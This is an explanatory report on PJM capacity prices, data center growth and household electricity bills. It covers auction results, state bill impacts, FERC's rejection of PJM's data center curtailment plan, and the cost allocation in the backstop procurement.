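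The companies that win these auctions take the risk that wholesale energy will cost more than they expected. When wholesale energy averaged $155 per MWh in January 2026, those companies, or whoever had sold them power in advance, took the loss. Large businesses on New Jersey's default service have less protection because they pay the spot price for energy. However, customers of that size get about 81 percent of their electricity through individual contracts instead, according to the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities (2026).

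The state held its 2026 auction from February 6 to 10, days after the storm. Winning prices for households and small businesses were only 2 to 4 percent higher than a year earlier. Bidders were pricing three years of power, and one expensive month has little effect on a three-year average. The board also gave PJM's price cap some of the credit.

### Bill changes in New Jersey and Maryland

The figures below are for an average New Jersey household using 650 kWh a month. They come from the 2026 announcement and the previous one (New Jersey Board of Public Utilities, 2025). "Other changes" is the difference between the bill the board projected for June 2025 and the bill it reported in February 2026.

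| Utility | Bill before June 2025 | 2025 supply auction | Other changes | 2026 supply auction | Bill from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSE&G | $155.84 | +$26.87 | +$0.75 | −$3.23 | $180.23 |
| Jersey Central Power & Light | $112.25 | +$22.67 | +$0.32 | +$2.23 | $137.47 |
| Atlantic City Electric | $162.60 | +$28.02 | +$10.92 | +$0.22 | $201.76 |
| Rockland Electric | $140.16 | +$25.48 | +$4.46 | −$1.17 | $168.93 |

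Bills rose 16 to 24 percent over the two years. The supply auctions account for nearly all of the increase at PSE&G and Jersey Central. At Atlantic City Electric, more than a quarter of the increase came from other charges.

The board's president called PJM's capacity prices "the main driver" of the 2025 increases. The size of the increases suggests that the staggered contracts gave households little protection from capacity costs. PSE&G's $26.87 increase works out to 4.1 cents per kWh. If only the newest third of the supply had changed in price, that third would have had to cost 12.4 cents per kWh more than the contract it replaced. Its entire price was 10.7 cents, so the older contracts almost certainly passed on higher capacity costs too.

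In a July 2025 statement, *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices*, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel estimated that higher capacity prices alone would raise monthly bills between the 2024/2025 and 2026/2027 delivery years by $10.43 for customers of Delmarva Power, $16.49 for Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE), $17.68 for Pepco and $20.81 for Potomac Edison. All but 83 cents of the BGE increase came in the first year, and credits tied to two old plants near Baltimore were expected to lower BGE customers' bills in the second.

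These estimates are higher than the $10 in the earlier example partly because that figure spreads capacity costs evenly over every MWh. Utilities pay for capacity based on their customers' demand when the grid is busiest. A household that uses 700 kWh a month draws just under 1 kilowatt on average, but it might draw 2.5 kilowatts on a hot afternoon. At that level, the rise in the capacity price from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day costs about $18 a month. A factory that runs at a constant rate pays much less for capacity per kWh than a household does.

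State regulators also influence when customers pay. Maryland's utility commission let BGE move some of its 2025 capacity costs to months when households use less power, CBS News reported. This avoided a larger increase during the summer but raised bills in the fall. BGE's customers were also paying a fee to keep a plant open past its planned retirement.

Some bill increases have nothing to do with PJM's markets. A Maryland Public Service Commission decision on Pepco's own costs, described in *PSC Substantially Reduces Pepco’s Multi-Year Rate Plan Reconciliation Request*, added 64 cents a month to the average household bill from April 2026. Hot or cold months also raise bills, even when rates stay the same. In August 2026, electricity sales in Maryland were 12.8 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026).

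After the July 2025 auction raised the capacity price by another 22 percent, PJM's Stu Bresler estimated that retail bills would rise by 1.5 to 5 percent at most, according to NJBIZ's *Auction prices spike*. New Jersey's results for June 2026 were at or below the low end of that range. Boswall and colleagues put the recent increase in bills across the region at about 20 percent. The money passing through PJM's markets rose 56 percent in 2025 alone. *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025* (Behr, 2026) described that figure as an increase in wholesale prices.

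### States where utilities own plants

In Virginia and West Virginia, the main utilities own power plants, and state regulators set rates that cover the cost of building and running them. These utilities still trade in PJM's markets, but the money they earn from their plants offsets most of what they pay for power.

Suppose two utilities each need 10,000 MW of capacity. One buys all of it, and the other owns 9,000 MW of plants. When the price rises by $241 per megawatt-day, the first utility's costs rise by about $880 million a year. The second pays the increase on only 1,000 MW, or about $88 million a year, as long as regulators credit its plants' earnings to customers. FactSet, a financial data company, finds slower price growth at utilities that own their plants.

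Owning power plants gives less protection when a utility has to buy fuel at high prices or when demand outgrows its plants. Average revenue per kWh, a proxy for retail rates, rose 26.3 percent in Virginia between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 21.9 percent in Ohio, 19.5 percent in Pennsylvania and 9.0 percent nationally, according to federal figures reported by Utility Dive.

Those percentages cover businesses as well as households, so they may overstate the change in household bills. Nationally, residential prices rose 7.4 percent and commercial prices rose 10.7 percent. Virginia has so many data centers that a change in what they pay can alone move the state's average. Virginia also started from a lower price, with an average for all customers of 11.41 cents in 2025, compared with 14.11 cents in Pennsylvania, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Average U.S.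 Electricity Prices*.

The residential prices below are from the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Residential Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), which uses federal data.

| State | Main source of utilities' power | January 2026, cents per kWh | May 2026, cents per kWh | Cost of 700 kWh in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Market | 23.13 | 23.27 | $163 |
| Maryland | Market | 20.61 | 21.77 | $152 |
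| Pennsylvania | Market | 20.19 | 21.55 | $151 |
| Ohio | Market | 17.59 | 19.52 | $137 |
| Virginia | Own plants | 15.87 | 17.61 | $123 |
| West Virginia | Own plants | 14.77 | 16.80 | $118 |

Retail prices rose in all six states between January and May, while PJM's average wholesale cost fell from 19.1 cents per kWh to 9.2 cents. In January, wholesale power cost more than households in Ohio, Virginia and West Virginia were paying for electricity and delivery combined. Suppliers with fixed-price contracts had to cover the difference, while utilities that own power plants can often recover high fuel costs later.

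The spring increases could have happened without regulators raising rates. Most bills include a fixed monthly charge, and when a household uses less power in mild weather, that charge is spread over fewer kWh, which raises the average price per kWh.

### Can data centers lower household rates?

Growing demand tended to lower average retail electricity prices in the years before PJM's capacity price jumped, as Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (2025). The researchers, most of them at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compared inflation-adjusted price changes across the 48 contiguous states from 2019 to 2024, using a regression to separate the effect of demand from other influences, such as rooftop solar, renewable energy mandates, natural gas prices and California's wildfire costs.

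A 10 percent increase in a state's electricity use was associated with an average price about 0.6 cents per kWh lower. Utilities had been spending heavily to replace old poles, wires and substations, and states with growing demand could spread that cost over more kWh.

A saving of 0.6 cents per kWh is worth $4.20 a month to a household that uses 700 kWh, but households may not have received it. The effect on residential prices was smaller and not statistically significant. Businesses accounted for most of the growth in demand, and Wiser and colleagues note that regulators have tended to divide costs in ways that favor large customers.

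The result is a poor guide to PJM after 2024. Through May 2025, the region was still paying for capacity at a price set when it had more power plants than it needed. With supply short, the same growth raises the price of all the capacity PJM buys, and Maryland's estimates of that cost are several times larger than $4.20 a month.

Comparing states can also miss costs that cross state lines. If data centers in Virginia raise the capacity price in New Jersey and Maryland too, prices go up in all three states, including any where demand has grown little. A regression that tests whether prices rose more in states with faster demand growth would miss the effect of demand on that shared increase.

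Wiser and colleagues cite PJM's recent auctions as a case where rapid growth did raise retail prices, and say that how long this lasts depends on whether developers can build affordable new supply. In a December 2025 presentation, *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, Wiser summed up the national outlook as "It could go either way." The consulting firm Charles River Associates also treats PJM as an exception in *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026). It expects capacity prices to raise bills in some PJM states but says the circumstances that caused this do not apply elsewhere in the country.

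### What state rules can protect

States can use special rates for large loads, known as large-load tariffs, to keep other customers from paying for a data center's local equipment. A separate rate class lets regulators track what it costs to serve data centers and charge them for it. Regulators can also require minimum payments, as those in Ohio and Oregon have done, and a deposit that covers some of the loss if the owner abandons the project.

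Suppose a utility builds lines and a substation that cost $25 million a year to serve a 500 MW data center. If the data center pays according to its use and draws only 200 MW, it pays $10 million and other customers pay the remaining $15 million. If it has to pay for at least 80 percent of the power it requested, it pays $20 million and other customers pay $5 million. A large enough deposit would also protect other customers if the data center closed after two years.

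These tariffs may even lower other customers' rates, according to Charles River Associates. PJM also encourages states to require stronger commitments from developers, which would improve its forecasts.

But a state tariff has no direct effect on the regional capacity price. Suppose Virginia makes a data center pay for all of its local lines, post a deposit, and buy its full share of capacity at the auction price. A New Jersey household that needs 2.5 kilowatts of capacity would still pay about $20.50 a month for it at $269.92 per megawatt-day, compared with $2.20 at the earlier price. The data center's demand has helped raise other customers' bills. New Jersey's regulators have no authority over Virginia's tariff, and a stricter New Jersey tariff would apply only to data centers in that state.

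A data center could reduce that effect only by bringing new supply or using less power when the grid is short. Otherwise, states can only soften the increase for households. New Jersey Governor Mikie Sherrill ordered bill credits to offset higher supply costs from June 2026, but the credits need other funding, and power plants still receive the full capacity price. PJM also wants states to check whether their default supply contracts protect customers well enough when prices are high. Longer contracts can delay an increase, but with capacity prices at $325 or more through May 2029, most suppliers will eventually pass that cost on to customers.

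## Can new data centers be cut off first when power is short?

PJM has no rule that lets it cut power to new data centers before other customers, although it has been trying to write one since August 2025. Each version would have let a data center connect without matching supply, but the data center would have been the first to lose grid power in a shortage. On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of the latest version, mainly because it intruded on state authority.

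For now, PJM responds to a shortage by calling on customers who have agreed to cut their use for payment. If that is not enough, it tells utilities how many megawatts to cut, and they choose which customers lose power. *Powering Reliability Through Market Design*, by PJM's chief economist (Graf, 2026), explains that the whole region shares these cuts, no matter who arranged supply in advance. A household in New Jersey could therefore lose power in a shortage that data centers in Virginia helped cause.

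### The 2025 proposal and its opponents

PJM's first proposal, released on August 18, 2025, created a category called "non-capacity-backed load" for new data centers larger than 50 MW. These sites would not have to buy capacity, and in return PJM could curtail them before other customers. PJM planned to ask for volunteers but could make the category compulsory if large loads caused a capacity shortfall.

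The offer was worth little to a data center. Capacity for a site with a peak load of 100 MW costs about $11 million a year at recent auction prices. Building the site costs roughly $3 billion, based on the Maryland consumer advocate's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt. The yearly saving would be less than half a percent of the construction cost.

Utility Dive reported objections from data center companies, power producers, utilities, governors and the market monitor. The Data Center Coalition said the proposal exceeded PJM's jurisdiction. Constellation Energy, a large power producer, agreed and added that the proposal discriminated against new load and overrode utilities' duty under state law to serve new customers. Constellation also objected on commercial grounds, because the proposal would have kept existing plants from supplying these data centers. A year later, FERC relied on similar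 arguments about jurisdiction and discrimination.

Other opponents doubted that the plan would work. The market monitor thought data centers that want power 99.999 percent of the time were unlikely to accept interruptions. It also warned that interruptions would become much more frequent if PJM added 10,000 to 30,000 MW of data centers without matching capacity. Exelon argued that national reliability standards do not let a grid operator plan routine cuts to one group of customers instead of ensuring adequate supply.

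LS Power, another producer, questioned whether PJM needed the plan. Its modeling showed the reserve margin staying above 10 percent, a level it considered fairly common in other regions. The two auctions since then produced margins between 14 and 15 percent, consistent with that forecast but well below PJM's target of 20 percent.

East Kentucky Power Cooperative warned that the plan would effectively cap capacity prices and discourage investors in new plants. The auction price can fall if PJM stops buying capacity for thousands of megawatts of data centers. Consumer advocates ask PJM to take data centers out of the auction because they want that lower price.

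### Connect and manage

In January 2026, PJM's board replaced the proposal with a framework called "connect and manage," described in its *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026). PJM would curtail a new large load before using paid demand response, unless the load, its supplier or its state brought enough new generation to offset its demand. The board wanted to protect the demand response business, because customers might stop volunteering if PJM called on them much more often.

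The board expected cuts to be rare and short, and thought data centers could switch to backup generators for a limited number of hours a year. PJM would decide how many megawatts to cut, while states and utilities would decide which customers to cut.

Unlike the 2025 proposal, the new framework kept these data centers in the capacity market. The board argued that excluding them would let them avoid capacity costs and leave existing customers to pay instead. It also doubted that excluding them would lower the price, because supply was so short that the price would probably stay at the top of the demand curve.

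Whether the price would fall depends on how much load PJM excludes. Excluding all data center load above the embedded trend would have brought the July 2026 price below the cap. Connect and manage would have changed who lost power in a shortage, but it would not have directly lowered anyone's capacity costs.

### The May 2026 white paper

On May 6, 2026, PJM published *Powering Reliability Through Market Design*, a white paper that treated data center curtailment as part of a broader choice about how the region should handle power shortages. The paper argued that the capacity market had worked for nearly 20 years because demand grew gradually and developers could build plants in about three years. Data centers can now connect much faster than new plants can open, and Graf told PJM's members to expect the imbalance to last about a decade.

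PJM called the main problem a "credibility trap." High capacity prices are supposed to attract new plants, but many customers have no long-term contracts to protect them from those prices. When bills rise, governments impose price caps or arrange emergency purchases. Investors then hold back because they doubt that high prices will last, so the shortage continues. In the paper, PJM offered three ways out, Paths A, B and C.

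| Path | Main change | Main drawback | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Long-term contracts must cover most load before each auction | Less flexibility, and more risk for consumers | Two to four years |
| B | Rules decide who loses power first | FERC and the states have to agree on the rules | Soon for new data centers, longer for others |
| C | Plants earn more from energy and less from capacity | Requires major changes to the energy market | About a decade |

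Path A would let the auction price rise in a shortage while limiting how much of the increase customers pay. If the auction price rose by $230 per megawatt-day, a supplier that needs 1,000 MW of capacity and has long-term contracts for 900 MW would pay about $8.4 million more a year, compared with $84 million more if it had no contracts. But contracts signed during a shortage could lock in high prices for years, and PJM acknowledged that sellers' market power would be a problem.

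Under Path B, customers would no longer all get the same standard of reliability. PJM proposed to start with large new loads that connect without new generation. It said these should lose power before the customers who had paid for the existing system. Without such a rule, Graf said, new loads would be "borrowing reliability" that they had not yet helped to provide. States might later choose different levels of reliability or give some types of customers priority.

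Path C would let energy prices rise further during emergencies, so that plants able to run then would earn more. Suppliers would have to hold long-term energy contracts to protect customers from the spikes. Graf called Path C "a decade-long directional commitment" that could not solve the shortages of 2027 or 2028.

PJM did not recommend any one of the paths and said it could combine them. Under its outline, long-term contracting would begin between 2026 and 2029, and PJM would test different reliability rules for large new loads from 2027 to 2030, Utility Dive reported. Graf thought the work on curtailment was necessary whichever path the region chose.

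Six days later, FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, told PJM's annual meeting that PJM's decision-making was "slow where it must be fast," according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *PJM Proposes Reliability Reset While FERC Questions Its Governance*. The Sierra Club called the paper "refreshingly honest" in *Principles to Guide PJM Market Reforms* (2026). Pennsylvania's consumer advocate was still considering the proposals in July, according to Felder and El Atieh's *Revisiting Root Causes and Their Implications* (2026).

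Power plant owners had already been asking for long-term contracts, but the reforms might not raise every plant's income. Analysts at Jefferies expected changes before the May 2027 auction that would lower capacity prices for existing plants and give new ones longer-term payments. These changes would help households but reduce the income of companies that benefit from the current shortage. For data center companies, the immediate concern was Path B, because PJM was already turning it into a rule.

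### Interim Resource Adequacy Service

PJM filed the rule, called Interim Resource Adequacy Service, with FERC on August 13, 2026. It would have applied to sites with a peak load of at least 50 MW that opened after June 1, 2027, and to smaller sites that grew past 50 MW after that date. Affiliated buildings within a mile of each other counted as one site, so a developer could not avoid the rule by dividing a campus into 40 MW pieces. But the filing's definition seems to leave out expansions at sites that were already that large (PJM, 2026).

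PJM could use the service only in delivery years when it had too little capacity, and only when it expected to run short of reserves or needed to prevent cascading outages. It would then cut power to new data centers before turning to demand response.

Suppose a utility's area had 1,000 MW of new data centers but only 600 MW of new capacity to serve them. PJM could tell the utility to cut up to 400 MW, and the utility would choose which customers to cut under a plan approved by its state. The state could have the utility cut data centers without new capacity first, but PJM would not name them in its order.

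A data center could earn an exemption by bringing new accredited capacity equal to its peak load or by receiving a share of the capacity from PJM's backstop procurement. PJM counts about 79 percent of a new gas turbine's output as accredited capacity, so a 300 MW data center would need a gas plant of about 380 MW. The exemption took effect only after the new capacity sold in a capacity auction.

PJM wanted the exemption to encourage contracts for new plants. Data center representatives had told PJM they needed clear rules before they could finalize these contracts. By August, 38 data center companies had signed a White House pledge to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation they need. The pledge is voluntary, but PJM's rule would have imposed a consequence on companies that did not follow through.

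Google arranged this kind of supply in October. It agreed to buy 890 MW of new output from upgrades at Constellation's nuclear plants for 20 years, according to the investment newsletter article *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026). The first upgrade is due by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032. Google will also buy power from 2,700 MW of Constellation's existing capacity in a separate deal, which probably would not have earned an exemption because it adds no supply.

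PJM also proposed to pay large customers for cuts in power use that it could verify. States would decide who funded the payments and whether a particular data center could receive them, according to GridBeyond's *PJM Board directs FERC filing on Reliability Backstop Procurement*.

The August plan reversed the board's January position on the capacity market. Starting with the 2029/2030 auction, PJM would leave new data centers out of the demand curve until they had matching capacity. PJM said this would protect households from higher capacity prices.

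| Version | Would PJM buy capacity for the data center? | How to avoid being cut first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-capacity-backed load (August 2025) | No | Decline to volunteer, unless PJM made it compulsory | Board replaced it |
| Connect and manage (January 2026) | Yes | Bring new generation | PJM developed it into the August plan |
| Interim Resource Adequacy Service (August 2026) | Not for uncovered growth from 2029/2030 | Bring new capacity or receive backstop capacity | FERC rejected it |

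The plan would have covered relatively little load at first. PJM forecast 17,071 MW of data center load for 2027/2028 and 21,470 MW for 2028/2029. The difference is about 4,400 MW, which approximates the load of data centers that would have opened between the June 2027 cutoff and the following summer. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different editions of the forecast. Cutting off all of that load would have offset about 60 percent of the 2028/2029 capacity shortfall. In most emergencies, however, PJM would need to cut less than the full shortfall, because its capacity target includes a reserve for unusually bad conditions.

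### Why FERC rejected the plan

FERC found that the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, Howland reported. According to Gayed, FERC objected that PJM's rules would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed," although states regulate retail service.

PJM had tried to avoid this problem by sending its orders to utilities and letting states choose which customers to cut. But its rules required each new data center to bring capacity or face earlier cuts. They also based the megawatts a utility might have to cut on how much of its data center load lacked that capacity. It would have been hard for a state to apply these rules without cutting those data centers first.

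Cutting off new data centers first would be discriminatory unless they differ enough from other customers to justify it. PJM argued that they do, because their rapid growth caused the shortage. Yet a 100 MW site that opened in May 2027 would strain the grid as much as one that opened in July, and only the July site would face earlier cuts. The strength of PJM's position depends partly on whether existing customers have earned priority by paying for the current system or all customers who pay the same rates deserve the same service.

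FERC kept two parts of the filing, the 50 MW definition of a large load and a registry of such loads, which took effect on October 12. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) called them "two small pieces," but the registry could improve PJM's forecasts by helping it find duplicate or canceled projects. The US Department of Energy told FERC that tracking projects could also "help assign costs for new generation to the customers responsible" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

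PJM may submit a revised plan. Until it does, FERC's decision leaves curtailment of data centers largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Hill.

A state can order its utilities to cut power to certain data centers first, or offer them a cheaper rate if they accept interruptions. It can also require new supply as a condition of retail service. Virginia's utility regulator had announced workshops on curtailment before FERC's decision. PJM planned to help draft model rates that states could adopt.

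These measures cannot fully replace a regional rule. Suppose PJM has to cut 2,000 MW across the region and assigns 500 MW to Virginia and 200 MW to New Jersey. A Virginia rule would protect that state's households by cutting power to data centers first, but it would not reduce New Jersey's share, so New Jersey might have to cut power to homes. PJM's plan would have directed the first cuts to areas with uncovered data centers, so New Jersey might have avoided cuts altogether.

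### Interruptible service that FERC allows

FERC allows some data centers to choose interruptible service. In December 2025, it ordered PJM to create three new transmission services for data centers that share a site with a power plant. FERC found PJM's existing rules unclear and inconsistent, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025).

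The first, an interim service, lets a data center draw grid power before transmission upgrades are complete, as long as PJM can interrupt the service. The second, called firm contract demand, provides a fixed amount of guaranteed service. The third provides power only when the lines have room and there is no emergency. A data center on the third service pays no generation capacity charge, because PJM does not have to plan for its load, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

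A 500 MW data center might get 400 MW from a power plant next door and sign up for 100 MW of firm grid service. If the plant breaks down, automatic equipment keeps the data center from drawing more than 100 MW from the grid. The company then has to cut the other 400 MW of demand or supply it with backup generators.

FERC also found that PJM's rules for netting on-site generation against load, which PJM had written for small installations such as rooftop solar, did not suit large data centers. Netting could make the data center in the example look like a 100 MW customer, even if it tried to draw 500 MW from the grid whenever its on-site plant failed.

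The December order made no findings about the capacity market or whether the region had enough supply. In June 2026, FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) largely upheld it. FERC also set some of the rates and terms for the new services, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). FERC told PJM to base the limit on netting on the size of the customer's load instead of the generator's size.

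The transmission services in the December order and the rejected August curtailment plan both make some data centers interruptible. Under the December order, the customer arranging transmission chooses among several services and can pay for one that is less likely to be interrupted. The August plan did not offer that choice to data centers without new capacity, which could not avoid earlier cuts by paying for ordinary service.

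### The June 2026 orders on large loads

On the same day it upheld the December order, FERC ordered PJM and five other grid operators to defend their existing rules for large loads or propose new ones within 60 days. FERC was responding to an October 2025 request from the Department of Energy to connect large loads to the grid faster. The operators also had 30 days to report whether they had enough generation for existing and new large loads, according to White & Case.

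*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that the orders did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted. But Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act. He called this "a statement of duty" and not a threat, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

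In July, PJM asked FERC to pause the case while it worked on a proposal. In November, it filed that proposal as a joint review of large loads and power plants. The review would not by itself determine who loses power if a plant opens late. Other November filings dealt with flexible loads and bring-your-own-capacity rules, Howland reported.

The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, offers large loads interruptible service until enough power plants or transmission lines are ready. FERC approved that service, and PJM cited the approval as a precedent for its own plan. The Southwest Power Pool's version applies to the companies that buy transmission for large loads, which may make it easier to defend as a federal transmission rule.

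### The market monitor's queue

The market monitor would make large data centers wait to connect until the region can serve them reliably, which would avoid having to decide whom to cut off. A data center that brought its own generation could connect sooner. In its November 2025 complaint, the monitor asked FERC to confirm that PJM already has the authority to require this wait and to order PJM to state that explicitly in its rules.

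FERC had denied the complaint by April 2026 because the monitor had not shown that PJM's rules were unreasonable or that PJM was breaking them, according to the New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC, 2026). Opponents had raised questions about state authority. Some agreed that large loads threatened reliability and affordability but wanted FERC to address the problem in cases already open, RTO Insider reported. FERC said it was considering the same issues elsewhere and expected more proposals from PJM.

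In January, PJM's board rejected a queue and declined to restrict new connections, citing federal and state interest in economic growth and the states' authority over retail customers. The board wanted to manage the effects of data center growth without limiting it.

A strict queue would be close to a moratorium for data centers without their own supply. The region is 6,831 MW short of its target for 2028/2029, so it would have no capacity to offer them that year. Even after the region closed that gap, adding new plants and upgrades at the rate of the July 2026 auction would support only about a tenth of the data center growth PJM expects each year.

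For other customers, though, the queue has a clear advantage over curtailment because it would stop demand that the region cannot yet serve from raising energy prices as well as capacity prices. A curtailable data center still uses power in thousands of ordinary hours each year, and it can make PJM run more expensive plants in any of them. The queue would also make shortages less likely.

The main drawback of the queue would be delay. It would hold up even data centers that could serve customers for years with only a few interruptions. Companies might build in another region or install generators that do not connect to PJM's grid. Whether the queue is worth the delay depends largely on whether data centers can reliably stop using grid power when PJM tells them to.

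### How flexible are data centers?

Data centers can reduce their grid use by postponing some computing, moving it to another region, or running on batteries and backup generators. Postponing or moving computing suits work that can wait, such as training an AI model, better than it suits payment systems or hospital records. Backup power can keep both kinds of work running, so a data center does not have to shut down when its grid service is cut.

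The 99.999 percent standard allows about five minutes of interruption a year. Synapse's study for Pennsylvania projected 0.59 shortage days a year in its main scenario for 2030. If each shortage lasted five hours, a data center would lose grid power for about three hours a year on average, more than 30 times what the standard allows. The August plan could have caused longer or more frequent cuts, because PJM would have used it before demand response. Data centers would therefore need reliable backup power that could run for hours at a time.

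During Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, the Department of Energy issued an emergency order that allowed PJM to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites as a last resort before blackouts. Many of these generators burn diesel, and air permits usually limit how long they can run. An emergency order can temporarily suspend these limits, but a permanent program would need generators that can legally run long enough. It would also have to address pollution and noise near homes.

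Graf suggested in presenting the white paper that higher energy prices could encourage data centers to cut back voluntarily. If a 100 MW data center costs $3 billion and has to recover that money over five years, each idle hour costs at least $68,000, or about $685 per MWh of power the site would have used. The average energy price in early 2026 was $87.57 per MWh, so shutting down would rarely make sense. It could save money in an emergency, when prices reach $2,000 per MWh or more, but a data center on a fixed retail rate doesn't pay those prices and has little reason to respond.

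Flexibility can also help when the region has enough power but a line can't carry it. Exelon (2026) proposed letting large customers connect before grid upgrades are complete if they accept enforceable limits on their use. Customers could meet those limits by reducing demand, using batteries or running their own generators, according to the American Public Power Association. Exelon said utilities would need new retail rates and a tool that identifies which customers to cut, when, and by how much. Cutting power to a data center in Ohio could help with a regional shortage, for example, but might do nothing for an overloaded line in Virginia.

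A dependable reduction of about 7,300 MW in peak load, roughly a third of the data center load in PJM's forecast, would make up for the missing capacity in 2028/2029. Before buying less capacity on that basis, PJM would have to know that the reductions would happen in a severe winter storm, when many sites might need their backup generators at the same time.

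## Who would pay for emergency purchases of new supply?

PJM wants to buy new capacity outside its regular auction, under contracts of up to 15 years, and bill the companies that supply electricity in areas where data centers are growing. Those companies can pass the cost on to data centers only if state rules and utility rates allow it. Otherwise, households and other businesses in the area could pay. FERC suspended the first version of the plan in September 2026, largely over how it divided the cost, and PJM now hopes to take bids in March 2027.

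### What PJM would buy

PJM's rules allow a backstop procurement after three capacity auctions in a row fall short, according to PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Workshop*. Only one auction had fallen short by January 2026, but PJM's board decided not to wait for two more. It argued that one-year capacity payments might not provide "the stable revenue streams needed to justify new investment," Utility Dive reported. The board also pointed to a slowdown in construction. About 2.1 GW of new generation came online in PJM through early October 2025, compared with 4.8 GW in all of 2024.

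The board set out the main terms on July 27, 2026, in PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026).

| | Regular capacity auction | Backstop procurement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sell | Existing and new capacity | New capacity only, including new demand response |
| Length of commitment | One year | Up to 15 years |
| Price | One price for all sellers in an area, now capped at about $325 per megawatt-day | Each seller's own offer, with an average of no more than $555 |
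| Who pays | Suppliers across PJM, according to their customers' peak load | Suppliers in areas with growing load |

A plant with a backstop contract would still sell its capacity in the regular auction. If its contract price were $500 and the auction price were $325, it would receive the other $175 through a separate charge. If the auction price rose to $600, the plant would owe $100. This arrangement, called a contract for differences, gives the owner $500 either way.

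At $555 per megawatt-day, 15 years of payments to a 1,000 MW gas plant would total about $2.4 billion, which would cover most of the roughly $3 billion it costs to build one. But every backstop contract ends in May 2043, so a plant that opened in June 2031 would get only 12 years of payments, worth $1.9 billion.

PJM would also choose offers by starting date first and cost second. A battery ready in 2028 at $540 would be chosen over a gas plant ready in 2031 at $400. The plan could therefore favor batteries, upgrades and demand response over the large gas plants that have the most trouble getting financed.

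If PJM bought the full 6,831 MW at $555 and the auction price stayed at $325, the separate charge would be about $570 million a year. For 630 MW, the low end of what analysts now expect PJM to need, it would be $53 million. Either purchase would make shortages less likely, but it probably wouldn't lower the regular capacity price by itself. Even 6,831 MW would only bring supply up to the 2028/2029 target, and at that level the price would still be at the cap.

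PJM is also trying to arrange private contracts between data centers and new plants. It asked interested companies to respond by July 21, and the consulting firm Charles River Associates is matching buyers with sellers over six to nine months. Each qualifying contract reduces the amount PJM has to buy.

### From the January principles to a postponed purchase

In a joint statement of principles on January 16, 2026, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states asked PJM to hold a backstop auction by September, with prices guaranteed for 15 years. They asked PJM to charge the cost to suppliers serving new data centers that had not "self-procured new capacity or agreed to be curtailable." Any remaining cost would go to suppliers that had not secured enough capacity for their customers. The governors also agreed to use their own powers to charge data centers and protect households, according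 to Advanced Energy United's *PJM Reliability Backstop Auction*.

PJM's board announced its own plan the same day. Utility Dive reported that the White House and governors wanted data center developers to contract for the new supply, while the board would assign the cost to utilities and other suppliers. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, was encouraged at the time by how well PJM and its members were cooperating.

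PJM held seven workshops between February 6 and March 5, then took five weeks to write a proposal. *PJM stakeholders advance data center backstop procurement plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's members approved a backstop plan on June 30. The board made some changes, and PJM filed the plan with FERC on July 31. PJM planned to accept bids from September 30 to October 21 and sign contracts before the December capacity auction.

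FERC ruled on September 29, the day before bidding was due to open. It accepted the plan but suspended it for five months and ordered a written hearing on how to divide the costs, what collateral suppliers must post, and what a utility owes if it leaves PJM. It also encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a better version, according to the energy lawyer Ben Duwve. PJM postponed the purchase, and Swett was by then calling the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

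PJM filed its revision on October 29. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), bidding would run from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and PJM would announce the results on May 10. FERC usually has 60 days to act on this kind of filing, so a decision would come around the end of December. Because of the delay, plants with backstop contracts will also miss the December auction, where they would have added to supply for 2029/2030.

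### How households could pay for a data center that never opens

Under the July plan, PJM would bill the suppliers that buy wholesale power for their customers instead of billing data centers directly. PJM would first divide the cost among local areas according to their forecast load growth. The utility that runs the local lines would then tell PJM which suppliers' customers were responsible.

The second step works only if the utility has a basis for naming the data centers. PJM acknowledged that if a state has no rules for this, "it is unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned." If a utility names none, PJM would spread the cost over all customers in the area, including households.

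Suppose PJM assigns an area 500 MW of the purchase because a large data center plans to open there. At a contract price of $555 and an auction price of $325, the area's charge is about $42 million a year. The area's customers have a combined peak load of 5,000 MW, and a typical household accounts for 2.5 kilowatts of it.

| What happens | Who pays the charge | Cost to a household |
|---|---|---|
| The data center opens on time, and the utility assigns it the charge | The data center, through its supplier | Nothing |
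| It opens two years late | Everyone in the area for two years | $42 in total |
| The developer cancels it | Everyone in the area for up to 15 years | Up to $315 in total |
| The developer builds it in another utility's area | Everyone in the original area for up to 15 years | Up to $315 in total |

The last case arises because the July plan fixed each area's share for the whole 15 years. If a developer moved a project from Pennsylvania to Ohio, the Pennsylvania area would keep paying for capacity that now served Ohio. A state could prevent some of these charges by making developers pay from the date they promised to open, whether or not they do.

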